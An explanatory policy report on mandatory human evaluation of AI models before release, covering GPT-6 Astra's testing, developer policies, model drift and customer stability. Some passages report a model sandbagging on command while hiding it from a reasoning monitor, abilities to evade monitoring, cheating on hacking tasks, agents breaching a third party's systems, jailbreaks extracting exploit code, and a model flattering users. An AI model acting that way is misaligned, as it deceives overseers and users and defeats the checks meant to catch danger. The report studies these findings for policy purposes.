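# Mandatory Human Evaluation of AI Models Before Release

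## How AI models are released now, and what the proposed rule would change

Companies release the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar products when they decide the models are ready. Most of the leading companies test a new model first, invite some outsiders to test it too, and publish a report on the results. In the United States, the outside testing is mostly voluntary. Some people want to make testing mandatory, so that no company may release a model until people have evaluated it. Such a rule is a pre-release gate, meaning a required set of checks, ending in a decision, that a model must pass before release.

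The argument is mainly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Their makers include OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

### What testers test

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to a user's input. Training sets these weights. A long first stage on text and other data gives the model its general abilities, and later tuning, called post-training, turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. During this process the developer saves snapshots, which are dated copies of the model whose weights do not change.

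Developers then add safeguards meant to stop harmful use, including refusal training, filters and monitoring. Refusal training changes the model's weights, but filters and monitors run separately, so a developer can release the same weights as two products. Anthropic did this on 1 September 2026 with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to their *System Card* (2026), the two have identical weights, but Fable is open to everyone and blocks more requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is available only to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards for some tests, because testers learn little about what a model knows about viruses if it refuses to answer.

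An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what someone can make it do. OpenAI ran all three kinds on one model in the summer of 2026. It gave the model known flaws in a browser's code and measured how far the model could turn them into working attacks. It gave the model very hard hacking tasks with a tempting way to cheat, and checked whether the model cheated. It also tested the model with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

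### One model, from training to release

That model was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI documented the run-up to the launch in some detail.

OpenAI trained Astra on a mix of datasets and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different approaches and is rewarded for those that work. The company controls this stage and can halt it. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks after what it calls the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models. During a hacking test, OpenAI's agents had broken into a third party's systems. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI used the pause to isolate its training systems better and tighten its alignment requirements. It delayed a larger training run, for future versions of Astra, until 28 August.

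The next stage was internal deployment, in which the developer uses a model in its own work. Before OpenAI's staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent, the model had to pass what the company calls blocking alignment evaluations, which test whether a model stays within its instructions and permissions, and then go through a period of restricted use. Automatic monitors tracked the model's reasoning and actions and paged people who could stop the work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes these controls, which already work somewhat like an approval requirement, though OpenAI both develops the model and decides whether it passes.

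OpenAI ran most of the safety tests itself. Astra got full marks on the browser flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second set from flaws that became known only after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on those too, and found two previously unknown flaws in the process. It never tried to cheat in the cheating test, while Sol tried in 56% of runs. It refused 91.5% of cybersecurity jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for Sol.

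In biology, OpenAI compares a model with human experts. If the model scores above a preset threshold, the company treats it as dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Astra passed the threshold on three of four tests, though one of those results depended on how refusals were counted. On 60 questions about hands-on laboratory know-how, it scored 63%, below the experts' 80%. But Astra had refused many of the questions, so OpenAI took the cautious approach of counting every refusal as correct, which raised the score to 90%.

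The UK government's AI Security Institute, the nonprofit SecureBio, and the security firms Irregular and Gray Swan also tested Astra before launch. The institute examined whether monitors could still follow the model's reasoning. When testers asked Astra to keep its written reasoning within certain limits, it complied in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for Sol. The institute concluded that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it actually does so. The institute had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent.

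The company then decides whether to release the model. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards, then advises whether the model is "safe enough to deploy". The company's leadership approves or rejects the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Astra was the first model that OpenAI found had reached "Critical", the framework's top level of danger, in cybersecurity. That finding raised the standard that the safeguards had to meet but did not forbid release, and OpenAI judged that they met it. The company had by then begun to write a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), so the roles may have changed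 since.

OpenAI published its safety report for Astra, called a system card, on launch day and kept editing it. On 9 September it added a warning that not having observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. On 22 September it corrected scores on a health test that it had run with the wrong configuration. OpenAI also used a staged release, which gives access to a few people, then to more, with the option to stop. At first, ordinary users got Astra with the strictest cyber safeguards on, while a small group of testers got the advanced cybersecurity functions. A wider programme for people who defend computer systems was to follow.

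### Who decides at other companies

Anthropic also ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house, and outside testers contributed to its launch decision. It used to imply that it would pause development or release if it could not keep the risk acceptably low. It dropped that language in February 2026, arguing that if it paused alone, less careful rivals would take the lead, as Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company now publishes regular risk reports. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to hold the company to its public mission, must approve a report when the decision to go ahead depends partly on how much risk the company adds to what already exists. Otherwise the new system relies largely on Anthropic's self-reporting. Williams and Freund still viewed the change fairly positively, because they doubted that Anthropic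 would ever have paused and preferred an honest policy to one it would not keep. Anthropic (2026) has since given the trust power to request outside review of the reports, and has clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

AI companies' published policies often leave unclear who makes the final decision to release a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" instead of committing to pause, and did not make clear who could veto a release. The scores measure what companies put in writing, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly. They also predate the 2026 revisions.

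The law so far works mostly through those documents. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it, so a company that promises little in its framework has fewer commitments it can be fined for breaking. OpenAI (2026) has also published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

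### How often companies release

A mandatory evaluation would have to fit between releases, so the pace of releases matters. Anthropic dated five system cards from 28 May to 1 September 2026, an average of 24 days apart. They cover Claude Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (9 June), Sonnet 5 (30 June), Opus 5 (24 July), and Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September).

Counted by product name, there were seven models, because two of the cards each cover a Fable and a Mythos that share weights. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 did not go beyond the most capable model it already had, so a rule covering only models that advance the frontier would have applied at most twice in that period. None of these counts includes changes that a company makes to a model or its filters between cards.

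OpenAI documented three models and one new kind of product in 26 days, according to the change log of its Astra card. It published the card on 3 September, added a section on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, and added another on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, on 29 September. These dates give only a rough measure of OpenAI's release pace because they may not be the exact launch dates.

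*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that outside testers often share a single, usage-capped connection to the model and hit the cap before they can run large or thorough tests before deployment.

### Three strengths of the rule

"No release without human evaluation" can mean at least three things, and people who agree on the slogan may want quite different laws.

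The mildest version would require that people evaluate a model and that someone sign off on it before release. Astra would probably have met this requirement, although many of its tests ran automatically and the rule would need to define evaluation by people. The rule would change little about how a company like OpenAI releases models now. It would mainly stop companies from quietly dropping evaluation and sign-off later, and bind companies whose own policies promise almost nothing.

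An outside-review rule goes further, requiring that someone independent of the developer do the evaluation and that the findings become public. A commentary in Fortune (2026) on 8 August cited that summer's hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic to argue that labs should not "grade their own homework". The public knew of the incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them, and no independent body could have discovered them, confirmed them or forced their disclosure. The point about disclosure seems right to me as far as it goes, but the incidents are an awkward example for a rule that applies at release. OpenAI's involved a model that was still in testing, so a reviewer who arrived just before launch would have been too late. Astra would have met an outside-review rule only in part, because outsiders tested it by invitation and their findings appeared in OpenAI's own report.

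The strongest version is a must-pass rule, under which a company may not release a model unless it passes the evaluation. This requires a standard set in advance and a person or body with the power to block a release. Astra shows how much would depend on the standard. OpenAI instructed the model to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, though it had caught nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried this covertly, the company probably could not catch it reliably. It published the finding and released the model on the same day, arguing that Astra had hidden things only when told to and was otherwise less likely than Sol to break restrictions. That may have been the right decision, but under a must-pass rule, someone outside the company might have had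 to decide whether the result counted as a fail.

### Two reasons for having one

Supporters offer two reasons for a gate, and they do not always point the same way.

One purpose of testing a model before release is reliability for customers. A business that has built its work around a model cannot easily run on software that keeps changing, so it wants someone to check each new version first. The useful check here is a regression test, which shows whether the new version still does what the old one did. Customers are often the best judges because they know which tasks matter, and companies already make some use of their judgment. Anthropic, for example, gave some customers early access to Fable 5, and they ran their own tests on it.

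The other reason is to protect people who never chose the model but could suffer from a cyberattack or a weapon that it helped someone make. Protecting them requires tests of the model's dangerous abilities, of its safeguards under attack, and of what it does when nobody has asked it to misbehave. Customers are poor judges of these things, and so are developers, because they want to release the model.

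A model can be safe but unreliable. OpenAI warned that Astra's new monitoring would sometimes pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT the user may get a chance to review the action and continue, but a task that a business runs through the API stops. The monitoring helps protect the public, which is a reason to approve the release, but it is a defect for a company whose overnight job it stops. An evaluation that tested only for safety would have let that defect through.

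A check at release suits customers because that is when they first use a model. The danger to others can start earlier, while the model is being trained or used inside the company. The evaluation nonprofit METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that tests before public deployment do nothing about this earlier danger. METR compared AI with research on dangerous pathogens and with nuclear technology, where security duties begin long before deployment.

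Harm to customers and harm to outsiders would also call for different penalties. A customer has a contract and can ask for a refund, compensation, or longer access to the old snapshot. Someone whose hospital loses its computers to an attacker has no contract with the developer, so the state has to deter the developer through fines or the power to block a release.

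## Why businesses want software that stays the same

The customers' case for a pre-release gate is that businesses rely on behaviour they have tested, and new models change that behaviour, often without any announcement. Because customers cannot easily detect these changes, someone should test each new model before its release.

The software developer Willison (2023) made part of this argument when GPT-4 was four months old, asking how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed every few months without documentation. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) gives the fullest published version. It describes models as software dependencies that can change while companies are relying on them, which is most of the argument, but it makes the customer responsible for testing. A business would write down what its system must do, test each update against that,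 and refuse the update until it passes. No one seems to have published a version that concludes with a duty on the developer, so the four steps above are a reconstruction.

### How much businesses depend on one model

Replacing the model in a working application takes more effort than sales pitches suggest. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey by the technology outlet VentureBeat of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the survey, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a live system in the past year while keeping the application around it. Of these, 70% said the swap took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% said more than a month. Only 13% found it almost effortless. The new model did as well as the old one or better for 55%. The other 45% saw performance drop and either had to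 rework the application or went back to the old model. Respondents were not asked why their companies had swapped models, so the results combine forced replacements with voluntary upgrades.

Engineers adjust the prompts, the tools that the model can call and the checks on its output until the whole application works. Some of that tuning is useless for the next model, so switching models takes more work. PayPal customised a small model for its shopping agent by training it further on the company's own examples. It later decided to do less of this, partly because it had to repeat the training for each new model. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the software company Box, told VentureBeat that executives often assume a newer model will give better results, but that this is often untrue.

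Some customers do change models often. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that models on Vercel, which hosts web applications, have a "half-life" of six weeks, and that most AI traffic there runs on models less than two months old. This may not contradict the survey, because traffic is measured in requests, and a few heavy users who always want the newest model could account for much of it. VentureBeat asked about finished applications that customers or staff depend on. Sudhanshu Bist of Upwork, a freelance marketplace, told Marshall that in a coding challenge he would let a small model finish what a larger one had started, but in a production system he would "probably stick to the existing model".

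Businesses rely on tested behaviour, at least in their live systems, but many also choose to move to new models quickly. They object when someone else decides the timing of a change.

### Changes between versions

The best-known evidence that models change dates from 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and the cheaper GPT-3.5 (*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*). GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether a number was prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of opinion-poll questions that GPT-4 answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1%, but its score on questions that required several Wikipedia searches rose from 1.2% to 37.8%.

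The programming result is the most useful one for a business. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code. Human readers would ignore these marks, but they stop a program from running. When the researchers removed the extra text, the June version scored 70% and the March version 52%. GPT-4 had got better at programming, but any software that ran its answers unedited would still have broken.

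The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study had found a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. In the version they read, every number in the arithmetic test was prime. The March GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June one almost always "composite", and neither did the divisions, so the March version scored well only because "prime" was always the right answer. The study's later text adds 500 composite numbers, and the March version still scores 84% on the expanded test. But those composites include even numbers and multiples of five, which are easy to spot. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30, which probably explains why they saw no skill. Both sides agreed that a product can break when the model underneath it behaves differently, even if the model is as capable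 as before.

The study compared two dated snapshots that OpenAI offered side by side, so customers who requested the March version by date could keep using it for as long as OpenAI kept it available. It measured the difference a customer sees when moving from one version to the next, but people often cite it as proof that providers change models silently. Chishti and colleagues, for example, describe the fall from 52% to 10% as happening "without any version change".

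### Changes nobody announces

To catch a silent change, someone has to send the same service the same request repeatedly. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, did this every hour for more than four months on 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies offer a model to other companies' software. They sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token (a word or piece of a word) in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Because those probabilities vary slightly between requests, the researchers compared each day's averages with the next day's and flagged a change only when the gap was far outside the endpoint's usual variation.

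The researchers flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none. Of the 37, 34 were on open-weight models, which anyone can download and many hosting companies rent out. When the researchers asked some of the companies what had happened, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Without their help, the researchers could not confirm the changes, and their method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware.

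Most services do not reveal the probabilities, so a follow-up study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), looked for changes using the answers alone. It searched for inputs on which two different first tokens are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change in the model then makes one of them stop appearing. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints changed. One change matches an entry in the public log of the hosting company Together AI, which on 29 January had redirected requests for one model by the French company Mistral to a different Mistral model. The log counts as an announcement, but a customer who had not read it would have been using a different model under the old name. Most of the models were low-priced, so the rate may not carry over to the leading developers' own services.

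The best-documented problems at the leading developers have come from the systems around the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why Claude's answers got worse for some users in August and early September 2025, although the company had not changed the model. A routing error at first sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine adjustment on 29 August made the error worse, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. Another fault put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A third, in software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips, sometimes dropped the most likely next word from consideration.

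Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints, and it did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its own evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

In the spring of 2026, three changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, made it worse, while the model that other companies' software used stayed the same, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, and told users so. A bug made the tool discard most of the model's earlier reasoning on every turn, so Claude seemed forgetful. A new instruction told the model to keep its final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. The bug had got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test,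 and the instruction had passed weeks of internal testing. Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations only after users complained, and one of them showed a 3% drop.

Required tests of new models before release would have caught none of these six faults. The length instruction was released on the same day as a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, but it was part of the tool and also made the older Opus 4.6 perform worse. Although the faults are strong evidence that behaviour can change without notice, they give rather weak support for testing each model before release.

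### What a customer can detect

Detecting that a model has changed costs almost nothing. Chauvin and colleagues put the price of their hourly check at $0.14 a year per endpoint, compared with $146 and $332 for two earlier methods. It is harder to find out whether the change matters to a particular business. The usual alarms are triggered by failed requests, but a model that has drifted still returns a well-formed answer. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a catalogue of ways in which faults in AI systems go unnoticed, puts the time needed to spot this kind of fault at between a day and several weeks.

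Suppose a service reads 10,000 invoices a day and gets 98% of them right. The developer releases a new version that is also 98% accurate, but 1% of the invoices have gone from right to wrong and another 1% from wrong to right.

| Invoices per day | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,700 | 100 |
| Old version wrong | 100 | 100 |

The service makes 200 errors a day before and after the update, but 100 of them are new, and the business has set up its other systems to handle the old errors. For example, staff might know which suppliers' invoices come out wrong and check all of those by hand. With the old version, they would catch all 200 errors. With the new one, they would catch 100, waste time checking 100 invoices that are now right, and let 100 errors a day into the accounts, or 2,200 in a month of 22 working days.

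Researchers call an item that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) measures the rate of negative flips among the items that the old model got right. For the invoices, that rate is 100 out of 9,800, or 1.02%. A business could check only the items about to flip if there were a reliable sign of which ones they were, but as the title suggests, the search for one sign that works everywhere failed.

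Real updates can change more answers than this. On questions from the American medical licensing exam, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, a drop of 4.2 points, while 12.2% of its answers changed. As many as 8.2% of the answers could have gone from right to wrong, about twice the drop in accuracy. Some of this is noise, because one version can give different answers on different runs. When the researchers asked a version of GPT-3.5 the same opinion questions twice, 2.8% to 7.0% of its answers differed, depending on the version.

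The invoice company can find its new errors with an ordinary regression test. Staff collect invoices whose correct readings they know and run both versions on them. A random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of the newly wrong ones, and with 300 the chance falls to about 5%. A business that handles 10,000 invoices a day can label a few hundred, though it would need more to estimate the rate of new errors well or to find rare errors on very large payments. The developer cannot run this test because it has neither the invoices nor the list of errors that the staff have learned to expect.

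Chishti and colleagues tried customer-side testing on a small scale, with 25 prompts and seven Claude models. Login code and database queries mostly held steady from model to model, but output in a fixed format, meant for other programs to read, did not. One model wrapped it in extra information, and another wrote JavaScript when the prompt asked for Python. A general score would hide faults like these. But the researchers tested by hand through Claude's website, where users cannot lock in an exact version, and some prompts passed on one run and failed on the next. When a database function passed every test one day and failed one the next with the same model, they suspected a silent change, though it could also have been chance.

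### Pinning, and its expiry date

The obvious remedy is version pinning, which lets a customer keep using one snapshot of a model until the developer retires it. The customer can test the next version at its own pace and switch when it passes. Anthropic's model names work this way, according to *Nothing Lasts Forever*, a summer 2026 newsletter article from aicentral.blog. OpenAI's names Sol, Terra and Luna stand for levels of capability, and the model behind each can change. A customer who uses one of those names never faces a shutdown date, but the model's behaviour may change without anything prompting the customer to test it.

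Pinning fixes a model's weights but not everything around them, so it would not have protected anyone from Anthropic's routing error. It also works only until the model is retired. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice before a model stops accepting requests, and it retired every Claude 3.x model between October 2025 and April 2026 on 60 to 114 days' notice, according to *When the Model Retires* (2026). A company can keep using an old copy of an ordinary software library for years, but every request to a model fails once it is shut down. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, exactly a year after releasing it.

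Sixty days is short for the companies in VentureBeat's survey that needed more than a month of engineering, since they also had to choose a successor. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a case study of a commercial question-answering system, puts the cycle at roughly 12 months, and every product on the old model has to move before its retirement date. Eddy (2026), in *As AI Models Age Out, Enterprises Pay the Price*, writes that a move involves retesting old prompts, retraining models on company data, and updating documents and staff training. Karen Panetta, an engineer Eddy interviewed, pointed out that good software engineering requires much of this testing anyway. Sometimes the code has to change too. From Opus 4.7 on, Anthropic's service rejects requests that alter the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are.

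A business that cannot accept these dates can run an open-weight model on its own computers, where nobody else can retire it. Renting the same model from a hosting company gives less assurance that it won't change, as the 34 suspected changes to open-weight models suggest.

Longer notice before a model is withdrawn would help these customers more directly than a test before release. Since July 2026, the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools, has required at least twelve months' notice before a feature is removed. Developers would resist a similar rule for models because old models take up hardware they want for newer ones.

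A mandatory review could even shorten the time customers have to switch models. When the US government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 in June 2026, the launch slipped by about two weeks, according to TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs*, which advises heads of IT to plan for such reviews. If a review delays the replacement by two weeks but the old model's retirement date doesn't change, customers lose nearly a quarter of a 60-day notice period.

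### Contracts and bank supervisors

Customers could also ask for stability in their contracts, but Gartner's *AI Model Updates* (2026), written for the heads of technology companies, recommends contracts that treat behavioural drift as a natural characteristic of AI and not a breach of warranty. It also recommends capping liability for decisions that AI makes without a person. Many of these companies build their products on someone else's model, so they would be passing on a risk that they do not control. A large bank might negotiate better terms, but a small firm that accepts the standard ones online will not.

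Gartner also makes a suggestion that is more useful to buyers. A company can set a minimum profit margin in its billing system, which then holds any automatically priced transaction below that margin until an executive approves it. This works whatever caused the bad price, including a change that nobody noticed.

Banks have long checked the models they rely on under official guidance. American supervisors issued such guidance in 2011. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it on 17 April 2026. The new guidance covers testing during development, monitoring in use, and validation, which means checking that a model's design is sound and comparing its results with real outcomes. It also covers products that a bank buys from vendors.

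The guidance differs from a pre-release gate because each bank checks a model for its own use, and the guidance does not stop a vendor from selling an unvalidated one. It is also not binding, and a bank will face no supervisory criticism for ignoring it. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because the supervisors consider them too new and fast-changing. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell says banks using such systems must still meet the general expectations for managing risk. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to work out what that means. The supervisors said in April that they planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI.

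### Outside approval of software changes

Software engineers argued about compulsory approval long before chatbots existed. The best-known evidence comes from DORA, a research programme, now part of Google, that surveys software teams about how often they release and how often their releases go wrong. *Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, reports DORA's finding that teams needing approval from a manager or board outside the team released less often and took longer to deliver changes and recover from failures. Their changes failed about as often as other teams' changes. Teams whose members reviewed one another's changes did better than teams needing outside approval, as did teams with no approval process.

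This evidence comes from surveys, and the cause could run the other way, since a company with fragile systems has more reason to set up a board. The boards also tend to read a description of a change without testing it. The failure rate counts ordinary failures, so a very rare disaster would barely change it.

A disaster of that kind happened on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, and it sent customers a small data file that specified what the software should look for. The file made the software read a 21st input where the program supplied only 20, and the computers crashed. Microsoft estimated that the fault affected 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations, which harmed many people who had never bought anything from CrowdStrike. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but people had to repair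 many of the machines by hand.

CrowdStrike's automatic checker examined the file before release but passed it because the checker had a bug. Earlier files of the same type had worked, which added to the company's confidence. The company did not try the file on a few customers before sending it to the rest. Even customers who had deliberately stayed a version behind for safety received it, because their setting applied only to new versions of the program and the company treated the file as data.

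The outage is a good reason to test changes on real machines and release them in stages. It does little to justify a board that signs forms, which DORA's results suggest would have slowed CrowdStrike down without making its updates safer. A mandatory evaluation of AI models could become the same kind of formality if the law requires only a signature. Requiring companies to try the model on realistic work, with a small group of users first, would come closer to the testing and staged release that CrowdStrike left out.

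### Tested models and stable models

The customers want a model to stay the same, and they argue from this that someone should test it first, but these are separate requirements. A developer can evaluate a model for months and then replace it a month after launch, and a company can run the same downloaded model for five years without anyone having tested it properly.

Stability can conflict with safety. When Chen and colleagues tried a well-known jailbreak on two versions of GPT-4, the March version directly answered 78% of the harmful questions and the June version 31%. A business that stayed on the March snapshot for stability also kept its weaker defences. A rule that made developers support old snapshots for years would keep many such weaknesses in use, which matters most to outsiders whom misuse might harm.

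If stability is the aim, a law could require developers to offer dated snapshots of their models, keep each one running for a minimum period, and announce changes to the surrounding systems as well as to the weights. The law would not need to require evaluation before release to do this, though a model that kept learning from its users would have no fixed snapshot.

A pre-release gate could still be useful to customers if it gave them time to run their own tests. A developer could be required to give existing customers access to a new model some weeks before launch, keep the old one running in the meantime, and list the changes in format and refusals that it already knew about. The invoice company could then find its 100 new errors before they reached the accounts. Small firms without engineers would benefit less from early access, but they could still read the list. The requirement would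 also have to cover updates released under an existing model name. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made GPT-4o flatter its users, kept the old name, and CrowdStrike's cautious customers could control only the updates that the company chose to call new versions.

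## What counts as a new model, and what counts as releasing it

A law against releasing untested models would have a gap if developers could decide which changes make a model new. A similar gap left CrowdStrike's customers unable to refuse the file that crashed their computers, because the company did not count it as a new version. The law would also have to define release, since a developer can use a model internally or share it with a few chosen partners for months before the public can use it.

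### Changes to the weights

When a new training run produces new weights, the old model's test results are a poor guide to how the new model will behave. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at refusing jailbreaks but much harder to catch when it failed a test on purpose. Few people would dispute that a newly trained model should be evaluated before release.

Developers also keep tuning models they have already trained, and these updates are harder to classify. Tuning tends to change how a model behaves more than what it knows. After a small update, the results of a test of its knowledge of viruses will probably still hold, but results for its refusals or output format may not. Tuning can also have side effects unrelated to its purpose. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on material meant to teach business skills and resistance to hostile agents, then left that material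 out of Opus 4.8's training because it had contributed to misbehaviour.

Customers tune models too, as PayPal did for its shopping agent, which produces models that nobody else has tested. This is a small problem for reliability, because the customer has the relevant examples and suffers most from mistakes. But tuning can also remove refusals, which can endanger the public. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* accepts that people can do this to downloadable models "sometimes with trivial ease". Someone who wants a model without refusals has no reason to submit it for testing.

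### Changes around the weights

A developer can change a product substantially without changing the weights. The easiest way is to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. Willison (2026) reproduced a notice to Claude about the weeks in June 2026 when Anthropic had suspended two of its models. Claude's training data ended before the suspension, so without the notice Claude might have denied that it happened. Most such edits are harmless, but an instruction to keep Claude Code's final answers to 100 words made the tool measurably worse at programming. Earlier test results still hold except where an edit affects them, and the developer may not know which ones are affected until it reruns the tests.

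Changing a model's filters can change its risks even when its weights stay the same. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out on 9 June 2026 with the same weights. Fable's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The US government responded to their report with export controls, and Anthropic suspended both models to comply. Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier.

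According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It notifies the user and passes blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also found that every other model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack, so the technique had not unlocked a capability unique to Fable. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past them still doesn't reach anything dangerous. The new classifier widened this margin, and Anthropic warned that it would block more ordinary coding and debugging.

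Customers could measure the loss in performance. Mercor, which recruits experts to help train and test AI models, compared the June and July versions on its own benchmarks in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*. Fable's first-attempt success rate on software tasks fell by roughly 10 points, to 54.8%. Its score fell from 61.3% to 59.3% on tasks that involve connecting systems, and from 69.7% to 50.3% on tasks that involve diagnosing faults from a running system's records. If the two kinds of task count equally, which fits the published totals, diagnosis accounts for about nine-tenths of the fall. On a separate benchmark of professional office work, Fable scored 43.6% in June and 43.3% in July.

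The weights had not changed, so the most likely explanation is that the filter kept passing work to Opus 4.8. Mercor also points to this, but did not publish how many tasks Opus 4.8 took over. Opus 4.8 scores 45.3% on the software benchmark overall. If it did equally well on the diagnosis tasks, it would have had to take over about 79% of them to account for the whole drop in the diagnosis score. If a block instead made the task fail, blocking 28% of them would have been enough. Both figures are possible, because a single debugging task can involve many requests, any of which might trigger the filter.

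A lower score on a retest does not always mean that the product has changed. The team behind another benchmark, BridgeBench, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on a test of whether models make up answers, and said that Anthropic had "nerfed" it. Blockport's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 ‘Nerfed’ Criticized* reports that the computer scientist Paul Calcraft noticed that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the score had barely changed. Mercor's comparison is more convincing because the losses fell where Anthropic had said the filter would interfere.

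Some of the June test results for Fable 5 still held in July, and others did not. The underlying model's ability to exploit a browser flaw had not changed, but tests of its resistance to jailbreaks were out of date. Anthropic says that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards. An accounting firm could probably have relied on its old tests, but a company that used Fable to find faults in its servers could not.

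The two purposes of a gate also conflict here. Customers want a warning when a filter gets stricter, because that can stop legitimate work, while people worried about cyberattacks want a check when it gets looser. When Anthropic announced Fable's return on 30 June, it said it would keep refining the classifier to reduce false alarms, and most customers were hoping for a looser filter. Kryukov and Petrov (2026), in *Agents on Rails*, tried Fable's successor, Fable 5.1, on programming tasks and reported with approval that "it does security work now".

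### When several models share a name

Even before the July change, the name Fable 5 covered two models. In June, Anthropic's own apps sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8, while other companies' software got a refusal unless the customer had turned on a fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article published that month by DeepLearning.AI, reports that testers of Anthropic's programming tool had to search its logs to find out which model had done the work, because the answer did not show it.

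Testers therefore had to choose which product to score. Vals AI, which tests models on business tasks, published scores for both. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.2% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable's filter blocked, and 55.6% when every refusal counted as wrong. The first score ranked Fable second, and the other ranked it 94th. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone and 17.6% of those where the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8.

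A developer can test both models thoroughly and still know little about how they behave together, because that also depends on when the router switches between them. An evaluation would have to cover both the product as customers receive it and the strongest model behind it without filters, which a successful jailbreak might reach. The product's score could still go out of date within days, because Anthropic can adjust the filter at any time.

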